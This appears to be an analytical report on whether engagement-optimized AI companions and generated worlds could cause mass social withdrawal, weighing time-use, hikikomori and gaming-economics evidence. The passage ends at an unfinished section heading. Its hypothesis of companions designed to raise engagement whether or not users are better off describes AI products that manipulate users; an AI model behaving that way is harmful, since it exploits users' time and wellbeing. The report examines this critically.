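# Could AI companions and virtual worlds built for engagement cause mass social withdrawal?

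## What would mass social withdrawal be, and how far has social life already declined?

Social withdrawal is a lasting fall in the time a person spends with other people and in work, study or civic life. It is mass social withdrawal when enough people withdraw to change the averages for a whole population, or for a large group within it such as young men. Some people fear that two kinds of artificial intelligence (AI) product could cause this. An AI companion is a chatbot that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support, even if it is sold as a general assistant. A generated world is a virtual environment that an AI model produces as the user moves and acts in it.

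The fear concerns engagement, meaning how much people use a product. Companies measure it by time spent, messages sent or return visits. Written out, the hypothesis is a chain of four links:

1. A company trains or designs a companion or a generated world to raise engagement, whether or not users are better off.
2. People use it more as a result.
3. The added time comes out of work or out of time with other people, which researchers call displacement.
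4. This happens to enough people, for long enough, to change a society.

Any of the links could fail while the others hold. The third fails if time with a chatbot replaces something other than time with friends. Americans watch television for 2.6 hours on an average day, half of all their leisure, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026), and an evening with an AI companion that replaces an evening of television doesn't reduce time with other people. The fourth link depends on how many people withdraw. If 100,000 Americans stopped seeing anyone at all, it would be a disaster for them but not mass withdrawal, because the national average for socializing would fall by less than one second a day.

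Debates about AI and human relationships are often not about this chain. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the arguments that guests on the Lex Fridman podcast have made about AI. On relationships, they counted 36 optimistic conclusions, 29 pessimistic and 33 neutral. They contrast Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion app Replika, with the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman. Kuyda holds that conversational AI can measurably reduce loneliness at scale. Huberman accepts the measurements but objects that real human contact is preferable, so relief from an artificial partner may not be the benefit that the measurements were meant to capture.

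Across the whole set, optimists describe companions reaching people who lack human contact, while pessimists describe companions displacing human partners. Both could be true of different users, and only about a quarter of the optimist–pessimist pairs directly contradicted each other. Causal claims were still the largest single source of disagreement, at 42% of the underlying disputes, and the extra weight of values and definitions in this debate was not statistically significant in so small a sample. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to be about questions that evidence could help answer.

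### Being alone, feeling lonely and not working

Being alone, being lonely and being out of work are different outcomes, but evidence about one is often used as evidence about the others. Surveys can record hour by hour whether someone is alone. Loneliness is a feeling, which *On Your Own*, a study of severe withdrawal among Dutch adolescents and young adults, describes as the sadness and emptiness of people who find their relationships too few or too poor. The study also notes that some people who withdraw have a stronger taste for solitude, and want to get on with a favourite activity or escape surroundings that overstimulate them. People without jobs may still have plenty of company at home.

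Japanese figures show that people can often be alone without often feeling lonely. Adnkronos' *4.5 Pct in Japan Constantly Feel Lonely* (2026) reports a government survey from December 2025 in which 4.5% of respondents often or constantly felt lonely, 0.2 percentage points more than a year earlier. The share was 17.3% among people who seldom eat with anyone else. Eating alone is clearly associated with loneliness, but more than four in five of them did not report frequent loneliness.

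Work and company come apart too. Americans without a job spent 39 minutes a day socializing in 2025, against 32 minutes for those with one. (Retired people make up much of the first group, so this is no guide to what losing a job does to a 25-year-old.)

An AI companion could make someone feel less lonely while they spend more time alone. If a trial measured only loneliness, that result would look like a success.

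### Two decades of American time diaries

The American Time Use Survey, which the Census Bureau has conducted for the Bureau of Labor Statistics since 2003, is the longest continuous record of how Americans spend their days. Between 2015 and 2025, average socializing among people aged 15 and over fell from 41 minutes a day to 35, while playing games and using a computer for leisure rose from 25 minutes to 37. The rise is twice the size of the fall, so at least half of the added time came from something other than socializing. Population averages also can't establish whether the rise caused the fall, because they don't show whether the people who played more were the ones who socialized less.

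The share of Americans who did any socializing on a given day also fell, from 38% to 30%. Dividing the daily averages by those shares gives the average time spent on days when people did socialize, about 108 minutes in 2015 and 115 in 2025. The overall average therefore fell because people socialized on fewer days, not because they spent less time socializing on those days.

Time spent socializing has fallen most among young people. Pandey, in *Americans of all ages are spending less time socializing*, compared the new figures with those from 20 years earlier and found that the average fell from 45 minutes a day to 35. Among people aged 15 to 24, it fell from about an hour to 35 minutes, so they no longer socialize more than the population as a whole. People aged 15 to 19 spend 1.5 hours a day on games and leisure computing, more than any other age group.

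Some of this decline predates AI companions. The average had already dropped four minutes by 2015, and chatbots that could sustain a long personal conversation became widely available only after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Pandey lists other causes that sociologists and psychologists have proposed: smartphones, remote work that outlasted the pandemic, bigger and more comfortable homes, food delivery, and the closure of libraries, coffee shops and churches. The writer Derek Thompson called the whole trend "The Anti-Social Century". Nobody in Pandey's account estimates how much each cause contributed, which makes it hard to attribute any further decline to chatbots.

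The Bureau gets these numbers by telephoning one randomly chosen person from each sampled household, once, and asking what they did the previous day, from 4 a.m. to 4 a.m. The interviewer records how long each activity lasted and, for most activities, where it happened and who was in the room or came along. About 6,100 people took part in 2025. Half of the assigned days are weekend days, so statisticians weight them down to their true share of the week. Because the survey asks about a single day, people don't have to estimate how much they socialize in general, which few could do accurately.

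It also leaves a lot out:

- Interviewers code only the main activity. Someone who texts friends all evening in front of the television has watched television.
- "Socializing and communicating" means face-to-face conversation and social functions. Dinner with friends counts as eating. Phone calls, video calls and texts have a category of their own, at 11 minutes a day. A board game with the family goes into the same category as a video game alone. So 35 minutes understates human contact, and a switch from visiting people to calling them would look like a decline.
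- The published tables have no category for AI companions. Coders would probably put a conversation with one under leisure computing, together with social media.
- Each person describes a single day. About 70% of Americans did no socializing as a main activity on an average day in 2025, and the diaries cannot show whether these are different people from one day to the next or largely the same ones.

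The last gap matters most here because withdrawal happens to a person over months. The same 35-minute average could come from a society where everybody sees friends a little less, or from one where most people carry on as before while a minority has dropped out of social life. People who have dropped out may also never answer the survey's phone call. The Bureau warns of errors if people who do not respond use their time differently from those who do.

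The 2025 data also lack diaries for 30 September through 11 November, because the Bureau suspended all interviewing during the federal government shutdown. Statisticians reweighted the diaries from 12 November to 30 December to represent the whole quarter, and those weeks include Thanksgiving and Christmas. Socializing averaged 0.68 hours a day in the fourth quarter, against 0.53 to 0.58 hours in the other three. The Bureau says it cannot quantify the effect of the gap, and that its data have historically shown little seasonality. If the holidays did inflate the fourth-quarter figure, the true average for 2025 is slightly below 35 minutes. The first three quarters alone average 33 minutes. The gap is therefore unlikely to have caused the measured decline, and may have made it look slightly smaller.

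### Young people outside work and education

National averages can hide groups whose lives already look something like social withdrawal. One such group is NEETs, young people who are not in education, employment or training. O'Rourke (2026), in *How NEETs spend their time*, pooled the American diaries of people aged 16 to 24 from 2021 to 2024. About 12% of young men and 13% of young women are NEETs, but male and female NEETs spend their days very differently.

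NEET men spent 7.8 hours a day alone, not counting sleep, personal care or work, compared with 5.6 hours for men of the same age who worked or studied. NEET women spent 4.6 hours alone, the least of any group O'Rourke examined and less than women who worked or studied. Many of these women are looking after people. They spent 3.5 hours a day on care, housework and errands, compared with 1.9 for NEET men. Those figures rise to 5.7 and 2.6 hours when they include time spent minding a child while doing something else. NEET men had 7.8 hours of leisure a day and NEET women had 5.5, mostly because the men spent roughly two hours more on gaming. The number of NEETs is therefore a poor measure of withdrawal, because about half of them are women, and NEET women spend less time alone than women who work or study.

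NEET men already had 7.0 hours of leisure a day in 2003–2006, before smartphones. Their time alone has grown since then, but so has that of young people who work or study. Economists dispute whether better games drew some of these men out of work, and these diaries cannot settle the question because they cover only one day per person.

In the diaries, "alone" means that nobody else was physically present. A man who spends the evening playing online with five friends counts as alone, just as he would if he spent it talking to an AI companion.

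### Hikikomori

Hikikomori, a Japanese term, is the most severe form of social withdrawal that governments count. The OECD's *Supporting Japanese people affected by severe social isolation* (2025) uses the word for people who withdraw from society and stay at home for more than six months without attending school or work. The official definition is broader than the popular image of a person who never leaves the bedroom. Under the Japanese Cabinet Office's definition, reprinted by Toshima City, a ward of Tokyo, a person qualifies after six months of going out only for hobbies, only to places like the local convenience store, or not at all. The definition excludes people who are ill, people who work from home, and carers and homemakers who still talk to someone outside the family. In Toshima's own survey, 11 of 452 people met the definition, all in the milder category.

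Japan's latest national count dates from November 2022. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *2% of Japanese Labour Force Could be ‘Modern-day Recluses’* reports that 230 people of working age met the definition, out of 13,769 respondents aged 10 to 69. That is about 2%, or 1.46 million people when scaled up to the population aged 15 to 64. With only 230 cases, chance alone gives a range of roughly 1.27 to 1.65 million. No newer figure seems to have replaced it, and Haberler's *Japonya'da 2022'de 15-64 yaş grubundaki her 50 kişiden biri hikikomori yaşıyor*, a Turkish news report of 4 December 2026, still relies on the 2022 survey. Rates are similar among younger and older people. The Asia Business Daily's *Japan Estimates 1.46 Million Hikikomori... "20% Due to COVID-19"* gives 2.05% for ages 15 to 39 and 2.02% for ages 40 to 64. The Japanese speak of an "8050 problem", in which parents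 in their eighties support a reclusive child in their fifties.

The Cabinet Office advised against comparing the 1.46 million estimate with earlier surveys because the criteria had changed. Those surveys estimated 541,000 people aged 15 to 39 in 2016 and 613,000 aged 40 to 64 in 2019, and the newer figure is about 27% higher than their sum. The pandemic also complicates the comparison. Koji Naito, a Cabinet Office official, said in Medical Xpress' *Japan govt survey finds 1.5 million living as recluses* (2023) that some people seemed to have met the definition only because COVID had discouraged them from going out. The choice of criteria can even change which people are counted. In the city of Kasama, researchers found little overlap between the people who fit the official definition and those who fit the psychiatric one, according to the University of Tsukuba's *Hikikomori Population Varies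 Significantly Depending on the Definition Used*.

South Korea's numbers look more alarming. An analysis of the government's 2024 youth survey, which the Korean newspaper report 파이낸셜뉴스's *은둔청년이 중년으로…'한국형 8050 경고등'* (2026) describes, estimates that about 537,800 people aged 19 to 34 almost never leave home for reasons other than pregnancy, childbirth or disability. That is 5.2% of the age group, up from 2.4% in 2022. A doubling in two years would be extraordinary, and there is a good reason to doubt it. Kim (2025), in *Social Withdrawal in Young Adults*, worked from the same two surveys and argued that the increase does not necessarily mean more recluses, since people who used to hide their isolation may now be coming forward. The other Korean figures in circulation don't help:

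- The Asia Business Daily's *Not About Money, But Pressure from High Expectations* gives 538,000 for 2021, almost the same number as in 2024, but for a wider group that includes young people who are isolated without being housebound.
- A separate survey of ages 9 to 24 classed 16% of its 19,160 respondents as reclusive and another 12.6% as socially withdrawn, according to The Korea Times' *60% of reclusive youth in Korea have considered suicide* (2025). About 70% of the withdrawn young people wanted to get out of their isolation.

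People in both countries mostly cite jobs as the reason they withdrew. In Japan, quitting a job was the most common reason, ahead of the pandemic at 18 to 20%, according to The Standard's *Reclusive faces of Japan checked out*. In Korea in 2024, 41.1% named difficulty finding work. The Korean analysis also estimates that the probability of being reclusive rises from 15.1% in the first month of a job search to 50.1% in the 42nd, compared with 2.7% for young people in work. Some of that rise is probably selection, because people who were already retreating would take longer to find a job. Still, it suggests that AI could increase withdrawal without companions, by making jobs harder to find. In an interview with 이 (2026), *AI발 고용위기가 고립 더 키워… 맞춤 정책으로 재도전 지원을*, Kim thought it very likely that AI's shock to the labour market would lead to social isolation, above all for young people looking for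 a first job. If Kim is right, a future rise in the Korean count would not by itself suggest that chatbots were a cause.

Games are the nearest precedent for a product that might pull people indoors, and many recluses play them. Withdrawn people may turn to games to make up for the company they lack, heavy gaming may crowd out the rest of life, or a third factor, such as a wish to escape, may cause both. Two recent studies followed young people over time to find out whether gaming or withdrawal comes first.

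*Longitudinal Relations Between Internet Gaming Disorder Symptoms, Depressive Symptoms, and Hikikomori Symptoms* (Ye, Fong and Yip, 2026) surveyed 1,560 people in Hong Kong aged 15 to 29 who played online for at least three hours a week, at the start, after six months and after a year. Its statistical model separates each person's usual level of symptoms from temporary departures from it, to test whether someone whose gaming is more out of control than usual becomes more reclusive than usual six months later. There was a weak sign of this among those aged 15 to 24, a standardized effect of 0.12 to 0.14 with a p-value of 0.07, which misses the conventional threshold of 0.05. There was no sign of it among those aged 25 to 29, and reclusiveness did not predict later gaming problems in either group. However, people with a higher usual level of gaming symptoms also tended to have a higher usual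 level of hikikomori symptoms, and those who played to escape real-world problems scored higher on both.

This fits the third explanation best. Ye and colleagues go further and conclude that problem gaming contributes to withdrawal among the young, but a p-value of 0.07 is weak evidence for that. By contrast, *Emotional neglect, hikikomori behaviors and internet gaming disorder in adolescents* (Calaresi, Verrastro and Saladino, 2025), another three-wave study, found that withdrawal predicted later gaming disorder but not the reverse. Ye and colleagues say, however, that this study used a simpler model, which cannot distinguish changes within a person from lasting differences between people.

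Neither study involved AI companions, but the same ambiguity will apply to them. If heavy users turn out to be unusually isolated, many may have been isolated before they signed up. The gaming results also don't rule out an effect on the most vulnerable players. Only 408 of the 1,560 Hong Kong players completed all three surveys, and those who dropped out tended to be younger and male, with worse gaming and hikikomori symptoms at the start.

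## Did better video games lead young men to work less?

Economists have also asked whether better games led young men in general, not only recluses, to work less. American men aged 21 to 30 worked 10.9% fewer hours in 2017 than in 2000, while men aged 31 to 55 worked 7.5% fewer. Consoles went online in those years, and *World of Warcraft*, an online role-playing game released in 2004, reached 10 million subscribers. In *Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men*, Aguiar, Bils and colleagues (2021) estimated that better games and computers had cut young men's working hours by 2.2%, a little under an hour a week. The figure comes from a model of how people divide their free time, not from an experiment, and critics object to several of the model's steps.

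Aguiar and colleagues used the American Time Use Survey to compare the time diaries of men aged 21 to 30 from 2004–2007 with those from 2014–2017. They excluded full-time students under 25.

| Hours per week, men aged 21–30 | 2004–07 | 2014–17 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid work | 38.4 | 36.6 | −1.8 |
| All leisure | 61.1 | 63.4 | +2.3 |
| Leisure computing, including games | 3.3 | 6.1 | +2.7 |
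| Games alone | 2.1 | 3.9 | +1.8 |
| Sleep, meals and personal care beyond 7 hours a day | 24.3 | 26.0 | +1.7 |
| Television and films | 17.4 | 15.8 | −1.6 |
| Socializing | 7.8 | 7.6 | −0.2 |
| Other leisure | 8.3 | 8.0 | −0.3 |

(Since board games count too, the authors concede that they may have discovered a Scrabble boom.)

Young men spent almost three more hours a week on computers and hardly any less time with other people. In Aguiar and colleagues' *Online Appendix for “Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men”* (2021), which uses the survey's original weights, television falls from 17.3 hours a week to 15.6, while socializing goes from 7.8 to 7.7, a change far inside the margin of error. Socializing is measured fairly broadly here and includes parties, dating, and civic and religious activities. The figures stop in 2017 and leave out teenagers, so they don't conflict with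 the steep fall in socializing among 15-to-24-year-olds in the newer diaries. For this decade and this group, the extra gaming seems to have replaced television, and possibly work, much more than time with friends.

It is harder to establish whether any of the extra gaming time came from work. A man who loses his job has more free time, and he will spend some of it on games even if games haven't improved. The rise in gaming could therefore be a result of the fall in work, and the model is meant to distinguish that from better games leading men to work less.

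### How the model values free time

Suppose a man divides his free time among gaming, television, seeing friends and so on. Write h_i for the hours he gives to activity i, and θ_i for the quality of that activity. In the model, the enjoyment he gets from all his leisure is

v = Σ (θ_i h_i)^(1 − 1/η_i) / (1 − 1/η_i)

with a further term, left out here, for each person's own tastes. The parameter η_i describes how slowly he tires of an activity. If it is low, the first hour is worth a lot and the fifth very little. If it is high, the fifth hour is nearly as good as the first.

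He moves time between activities until one more hour of any of them is worth the same to him. Call that common value ω. The hours he then chooses are

h_i = θ_i^(η_i − 1) × ω^(−η_i)

Now give him more free time. An extra hour is worth a little less than before, so ω falls, and a disproportionate share of the new time goes to whatever he tires of slowly. When his total leisure rises by 1%, his time on activity i rises by β_i percent, where

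β_i = η_i / η̄

and η̄ is the average of all the η's, weighted by each activity's share of his leisure. A curve of time on one activity against total leisure is a leisure Engel curve, named after the curves that economists draw for spending against income. Its slope, on logarithmic scales, is β_i. Aguiar and colleagues call an activity with a slope above 1 a leisure luxury.

To estimate the slopes, they needed some men to have more free time than others for reasons unrelated to how much the men liked games. The Great Recession created such differences because it hit some states and industries much harder than others. They sorted 6,780 young men into 281 groups by education, industry, type of state and period, and averaged the diaries within each group. Averaging also helps because each diary covers only one day. They then looked at how the division of leisure changed as a group's total leisure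 rose or fell.

Young men's slope for leisure computing was 2.48, compared with 1.19 for television, 0.97 for other leisure, and 0.76 for sleep and personal care. Socializing had the lowest slope, 0.46, though with a wide margin of error. On these estimates, a young man who gains six hours of free time a week spends about 20 minutes of it socializing. Computing was less of a luxury for older men and for women, with slopes between 1.4 and 1.8.

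The estimates depend on the assumption that the groups with the most free time had no special liking for games. If they liked games more, the true slope is flatter, less of the growth in gaming is due to free time, and the model understates the role of technology. When the authors compared each industry only with itself over time, the slope for computing fell to 1.53, and the estimated effect on the value of free time rose from 2.5% to 3.1%. The bias could also run in the opposite direction.

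### Separating better games from more free time

Computing time grew from 3.3 hours to 6.1 between the two periods, a rise of more than 80%. The percentages in this calculation are changes in logarithms, so the rise is counted as 60%.

To estimate how much computing time would have grown from extra free time alone, Aguiar and colleagues compared it with time spent on sleep, meals and personal care, whose quality had not changed. Time on those activities grew by 6.7%. The slope of the Engel curve for computing is 3.3 times the slope for those activities, so with no change in technology, computing time should have grown by about 22% (3.3 × 6.7), a movement along the curve. The authors attribute the other 38 percentage points, a shift of the whole curve, to better technology.

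Sleep is a debatable yardstick. Recorded sleep grew faster than leisure as a whole, possibly just because coders changed how they classified it. Using sleep also gives more cautious estimates. When the authors used all other leisure instead, the part they attributed to technology rose from 38 points to 60, and the estimated loss of working hours rose from 2.2% to 3.4%.

Even someone who distrusts the model would find it very hard to deny some shift towards games. Men's total leisure rose by 2.3 hours while their computing time rose by 2.7, so they spent less time on other leisure. With fixed Engel curves, that could happen only if people spent less time on other leisure as their total leisure grew, but in the study, time on every activity rises with total leisure.

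The shift labelled "technology" may include more than better games, though, because the model counts any change in average tastes as a change in quality. It also infers quality from time spent, so a game that kept men playing longer without giving them more enjoyment would register as a better game. This is a serious limitation for products designed to raise engagement. In the model, men work less because their free time has improved, and the model doesn't allow for them playing more than they want to.

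### From the value of free time to hours of work

The last step is to estimate how much improvements in games raised ω, the value of an extra hour of leisure, and how that affected work. Combining two of the paper's equations gives a shortcut.

The first holds total leisure fixed and improves one activity. Better games draw hours away from everything else, and the hours that remain for everything else become more valuable. Writing s_i for the activity's share of leisure, the effect on the value of time is

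Δln ω = s_i (η_i − 1) Δln θ_i / η̄

The second recovers the change in quality from the diaries, using a yardstick activity j. Rearranged, it is

(η_i − 1) Δln θ_i = Δln h_i − (β_i / β_j) Δln h_j

The right-hand side is the growth in time that free time doesn't explain, which for young men's computing was the 38 points. Call it g_i. The left-hand side also appears in the first equation, so g_i can take its place there:

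Δln ω ≈ s_i × g_i / η̄

The rise in the value of free time is thus the activity's share of leisure, times its quality-driven growth, divided by η̄. For young men the share was 7.8% and the growth 38.3%. The authors put η̄ at 1.19, based on how leisure varies over a lifetime with the value of people's time, which earlier work had inferred from how hard people shop for low prices. The result is 0.078 × 0.383 / 1.19 = 0.025, or 2.5%, the same as the paper's own figure. It also works for the other groups:

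| Group | Computing's share of leisure | Quality-driven growth | Value of time, by the shortcut | Value of time, in the paper | Effect on work hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men 21–30 | 7.8% | 38.3% | +2.5% | +2.5% | −2.2% |
| Women 21–30 | 3.6% | 32.1% | +1.0% | +1.0% | −0.8% |
| Men 31–55 | 3.7% | −8.2% | −0.3% | −0.3% | +0.2% |
| Women 31–55 | 3.2% | 3.8% | +0.1% | +0.1% | −0.1% |

(The shares for the two older groups are averages of the two periods.) Young women's computing improved almost as much as young men's, but it took up less than half as much of their leisure, so it had less than half the effect. The shortcut doesn't require a separate estimate of how much the technology improved, so it can give a rough figure for any new leisure product, including an AI one. It holds for small changes because it treats the share of leisure as constant, but computing's share of young men's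 leisure rose from about 5% to nearly 10%. It also relies on the paper's benchmark assumption that overall wellbeing rises linearly with the enjoyment of leisure. Without that assumption, the formula has another factor.

A 2.5% rise in the value of free time reduces people's willingness to work as much as a 2.5% wage cut would. Economists measure this response with the Frisch elasticity, the percentage change in hours worked when wages change by 1% but lifetime wealth stays the same. Aguiar and colleagues took a value of 0.86 from earlier research, combining 0.54 for changes in the hours of people with jobs and 0.32 for changes in whether people have a job. Multiplying 2.5% by 0.86 gives their headline estimate, a 2.2% drop in hours, or about 50 minutes of a 38-hour week.

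The paper describes this as nearly half of the 4.5% decline in young men's hours, and nearly three-quarters of the gap between their decline and that of older men. Those fractions are less certain than the 50 minutes. The diaries show a decline of 1.8 hours a week, with a standard error of one hour. The much larger Current Population Survey shows a decline of 2.7 hours between the same periods, and 50 minutes is about 30% of that. The fractions also depend on the assumption that employers would have hired every young man who wanted to work at the going wage. Other plausible values for the model's parameters give effects between 1.5% and 5.2%. An earlier 2017 draft by Aguiar and colleagues put the range at 1.5% to 3.0%, and much of the criticism responds to that version.

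### Did games draw men out of work, or fill time they already had?

Kimbrough (2019), in *Xboxes and Ex-workers?*, used the same diaries and concluded that games were probably not the cause. People in their twenties spent more time gaming, but they cut their television and video watching by more, so their total time on the two fell. On this reading, the extra gaming time came from television rather than from work.

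A shift from television to games is consistent with the model, in which better games take time from every other activity. It would be a problem if the two were close substitutes, because better games would then mostly replace television without making an extra free hour much more valuable. Aguiar and colleagues tested for this with televised sport. On days with major events such as the Olympics or the World Cup, people watched 10.8 more minutes of television, and their gaming and computer time didn't fall. Men who spent more time on computers also gave slightly more of their remaining leisure to television. The sports test covers all adults in the sample because the estimates for young men alone were too noisy. What people do on the day of a big event may also be a poor guide to how one habit replaces another over ten years.

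Kimbrough attributes the increase in gaming to a change in social norms, which made it more acceptable for men to keep playing into their twenties, especially if they were studying or out of work. Men born after 1985 played about as much at 23 as men born slightly earlier had at 21, and by 25 the difference between the cohorts had shrunk. Most of the increase came from men living with their parents. In 2004–2006 they played about two hours a week, like other young men. By 2015–2017 they played more than six hours, and the others fewer than three. Kimbrough argues that better technology should have affected all young men alike.

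That test seems too strict, because hours spent on a leisure luxury should grow most among people with the most free time. Men with jobs also played more, going from 1.9 hours a week to 3.2 in Aguiar and colleagues' figures. Still, the model doesn't readily explain why gaming hours diverged so much between two groups that both started at two hours, unless the kinds of men living with their parents had changed by the end.

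The explanation depends on whether gaming or being out of work became more acceptable for young men. If gaming did, their free time became more valuable, and the argument that better leisure drew them away from work still holds, with norms rather than technology as the cause. If being out of work did, games were just how they filled the time. Abraham and Kearney (2020), who reviewed explanations for the long decline in American employment, could not rule out that being out of work had become more acceptable. They note that 67% of young men without jobs lived with a parent or close relative in 2012–2015, up from 46% in 2000–2003. Young women also became more likely to live with relatives, though they took to games much less, so games are very unlikely to be the main reason for the move home.

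Kimbrough's most direct evidence comes from men who had just stopped working. The time-use survey interviews people two to five months after an earlier interview about employment, so Kimbrough could identify men who had a job at the first interview but not at the second. Between 2010 and 2017, men with jobs played video games for 3.0 hours a week. Men who had recently left work and were not looking for another job played for 4.1 hours, which was not a statistically significant difference from men with jobs. Men who had been out of the labour force for longer played for 10.4 hours.

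If men were quitting to play, the recent leavers should have been playing much more than that. This is good evidence against the popular story that young men give up their jobs to play video games, but weaker evidence against the model, which implies only a small change in the lowest wage at which a man will work. That change could lead men to search longer after a layoff or start their first job later, and comparing recent leavers with employed men would miss both effects.

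The jump from 4.1 hours to 10.4 may mean that heavy gaming develops after men stop working, or equally that heavy players stay out of work longest. With one diary per man, researchers can't tell which. Aguiar and colleagues' model is static and doesn't include habits, but they do discuss the possibility that men fill their days with games in a recession, acquire the skill or the taste, and then find work less attractive when jobs return. In Chicago Booth's *Video Killed the Radio Star*, Erik Hurst, one of the authors, worried about what would happen to such men in their thirties and forties, when weak demand for their labour would combine with the effects of years without experience. If gaming does become a habit in this way, it could prolong withdrawal that something else had started, but nobody has measured this effect in these data.

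### The case for weak demand

Abraham and Kearney object mainly to the method. Better games arrived everywhere at about the same time, so there was no comparison group of young men without them. Aguiar and colleagues' model relies on theory instead, and its estimates depend on "a good many unverifiable modeling assumptions". They considered using the spread of broadband as a comparison, but American cities already had high-speed internet before the diaries began. Abraham and Kearney call the mechanism worth considering, but find stronger evidence overall for causes on the employers' side.

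They also ask why games that any man can buy should have affected only the young. In the model, older men were unaffected because their computing didn't increase and is less of a luxury for them, but this describes the difference between the age groups without explaining it.

A weak job market might explain the whole gap. In an analysis that appears in Quartz's *Young men are working a lot less*, the economist Ernie Tedeschi found that young men's hours closely tracked economic factors common to American workers of all ages and education levels. Young men went through bad recessions in 2001 and 2008 without time to recover in between. Their hours then rose from a low of 29 a week in 2010 to almost 33 by May 2017, even though games had presumably not become less appealing.

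The authors reply that if employers had lost interest in young men in particular, young men's pay should have fallen relative to older men's, and it didn't. They acknowledge a gap in this argument, since a young man may turn down a job that pays as well as before if it no longer leads to a better one, while an older man with bills to pay takes it. They also never claimed that games caused the collapse of 2008. Young men's hours fell by about 10% in those years, and the authors' method attributes only a tenth of that drop to computers.

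Other countries had the same games. The Manhattan Institute's *More Gaming Doesn't Mean Less Work* compared the four countries with the highest game revenue per person. In Japan and the United Kingdom, the gap in employment between men in their late twenties and men aged 35 to 44 was about the same as in 2000. In South Korea the gap had widened a great deal, but it began widening in the early 1990s, well before online consoles. The comparison is crude because it uses employment rates, while the American study uses hours. Other differences between countries could easily hide an effect of 2%, but the comparison is evidence against a large one.

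The 2.2% estimate is reasonable, but the effect it describes may not have happened. Young men did shift free time towards games. Better games would have slightly reduced their work if they respond to better leisure as they do to lower wages, but none of these studies observed them doing so.

### Cheaper leisure and shorter hours

Leisure can also become more attractive by getting cheaper. *Cheap Thrills* (Kopytov, Roussanov and Taschereau-Dumouchel, 2020) studies the price of recreation, including televisions, toys, sports equipment, streaming and cinema tickets. In the United States, this price has fallen by more than half since 1900, relative to other prices. It also fell in all 42 countries in the data, by an average of 1.48% a year. If such goods make free time more enjoyable, lower prices should lead people to work less.

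Their model allows for two influences on hours: rising wages, which let people afford more leisure, and falling recreation prices. Countries where recreation prices fell one percentage point a year faster saw hours per person grow about a quarter of a point more slowly. Given the average fall in prices, this implies that cheaper recreation reduced hours by 0.36% a year, a third of the 1.08% that the authors attribute to higher wages. For American men since 1979, whose median earnings barely rose, they calculate that cheaper recreation explains about 70% of the 0.25% annual decline in hours.

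There are two reasons to discount these numbers. First, the two effects together imply that hours should have fallen by 1.4% a year, but they fell by only 0.3%. A constant term makes up the difference, standing for trends outside the model such as women's entry into paid work. Second, adding the price of household appliances and furnishings lowers the estimated effect of recreation prices from 0.24 to about 0.15, which reduces the share for American men from 70% to roughly 40%.

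Kopytov and colleagues also compared groups of Americans who spend their leisure money differently. Young people without a high-school diploma spend heavily on audio and video equipment, whose price has fallen by 60% since 1980. Older graduates spend more on items such as club memberships and admissions, which have become about 20% more expensive. To get better evidence of causation, the researchers predicted each group's prices from what it bought in the 1980s. Groups whose leisure became cheaper reduced their working hours relative to the others, and this accounts for much of the growing gap in free time between less and more educated Americans.

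The evidence is better for explaining why leisure grew more in some groups than for measuring how much cheap entertainment reduced work overall. Taken literally, the estimate implies that cheaper recreation cut the working hours of the least educated young adults by about a fifth between 1990 and 2016, but their hours fell by less than 4%. In the model, an unexplained upward trend in hours accounts for most of the gap.

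### Evidence from natural experiments

Television allows a comparison that games do not, because regulation made American stations open at different times. Fenton and Koenig (2025), in *Labor Supply and Entertainment Innovations*, matched station launches to Social Security records of who was working. A launch lowered the probability of working by around 0.3 percentage points, mostly because more older people retired. According to the American Economic Association's *Entertainment technology and work behavior* (2025), the people affected were already close to retiring.

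So a new entertainment technology can reduce work, which the game studies could not show directly. The effect was small given that television became the largest single use of American leisure time, although 0.3 points is the effect of one station opening, not of television as a whole. The effect was also among people who could stop working in a socially accepted way and had a pension to live on. For a 25-year-old, the nearest equivalent may be living with his parents.

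Entertainment can also lead people to work more. Nieto Castro (2020), in *Television and the Labour Supply*, found that mothers did more part-time work and self-employment when Britain switched to digital television. Their housework fell, possibly because more channels kept the children busy. Time spent watching television can replace chores instead of paid work.

The strongest recent evidence on young people comes from China and concerns wages rather than hours worked. In *Digital Distractions with Peer Influence*, Barwick, Chen and colleagues (2024) followed three cohorts of students at a Chinese university for up to four years and into their first jobs. To separate the effect of phones from the traits of people who use them a lot, they used the university's random assignment of roommates, a government limit on gaming by minors, and the launch of a popular game, each of which changed phone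 use for reasons unrelated to a student's character. An increase in app use of one standard deviation, roughly the difference between a typical student and one in the top sixth, lowered later wages by 2.3%. Consistent with this, location data showed that heavy users spent less time in study halls, missed more classes or came late, and slept less.

These students had learned less, and employers paid them less. That differs from Aguiar and colleagues' model, in which men decide that leisure is worth more than a wage. A survey of working hours would have missed the loss while it was happening, because most of the students were not yet working.

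## Did television, the internet and social media reduce time with other people?

Young men seem to have taken most of their extra gaming time from television, which was once a new technology itself. In 1996 the political scientist Robert Putnam blamed it for serious damage to American social capital, the networks, norms and trust that let people act together. In time diaries from 1965 to 1985, informal socializing fell by perhaps a quarter, and time in clubs and organizations fell by about half.

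Socializing in the American Time Use Survey fell by a similar amount, about 22%, over the past 20 years. The two sets of diaries don't measure quite the same thing, but a decline of roughly this size had already happened before most homes had the internet.

Putnam found that civic life declined mostly because later generations took part less than earlier ones. After adjusting for education, Americans born in the early 1920s belonged to about 1.9 associations each and those born in the late 1960s to about 1.1, and people did not join more groups as they aged. So he looked for something that had changed while the later generations were growing up. The share of American homes with a television rose from about 10% in 1950 to 90% in 1959. People who watched a lot of television belonged to fewer groups and trusted others less than people of similar age, income and education who watched little.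 From this correlation, he estimated that the growth in viewing might account for a quarter to a half of the lost social capital.

The estimate assumes that if light viewers watched more, they would become like heavy viewers. But people with few friends or no clubs nearby have more empty evenings to fill with television. Some people may also just be more active than others. In the same essay, Americans who worked long hours watched almost 30% less television but spent no less time on organizations. The timing doesn't settle whether television was the cause either, because television reached nearly everyone within a decade, and anything else that set the post-war generations apart would fit the timing equally well.

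Putnam acknowledged that most such studies are ambiguous about cause. His best evidence was a study of only three Canadian towns, where people of all ages took part in fewer community activities after television arrived. He later said in The American Prospect that he thought he had overlooked growing inequality, growing diversity and the decay of organizations that mobilize people.

### Television in Javanese villages

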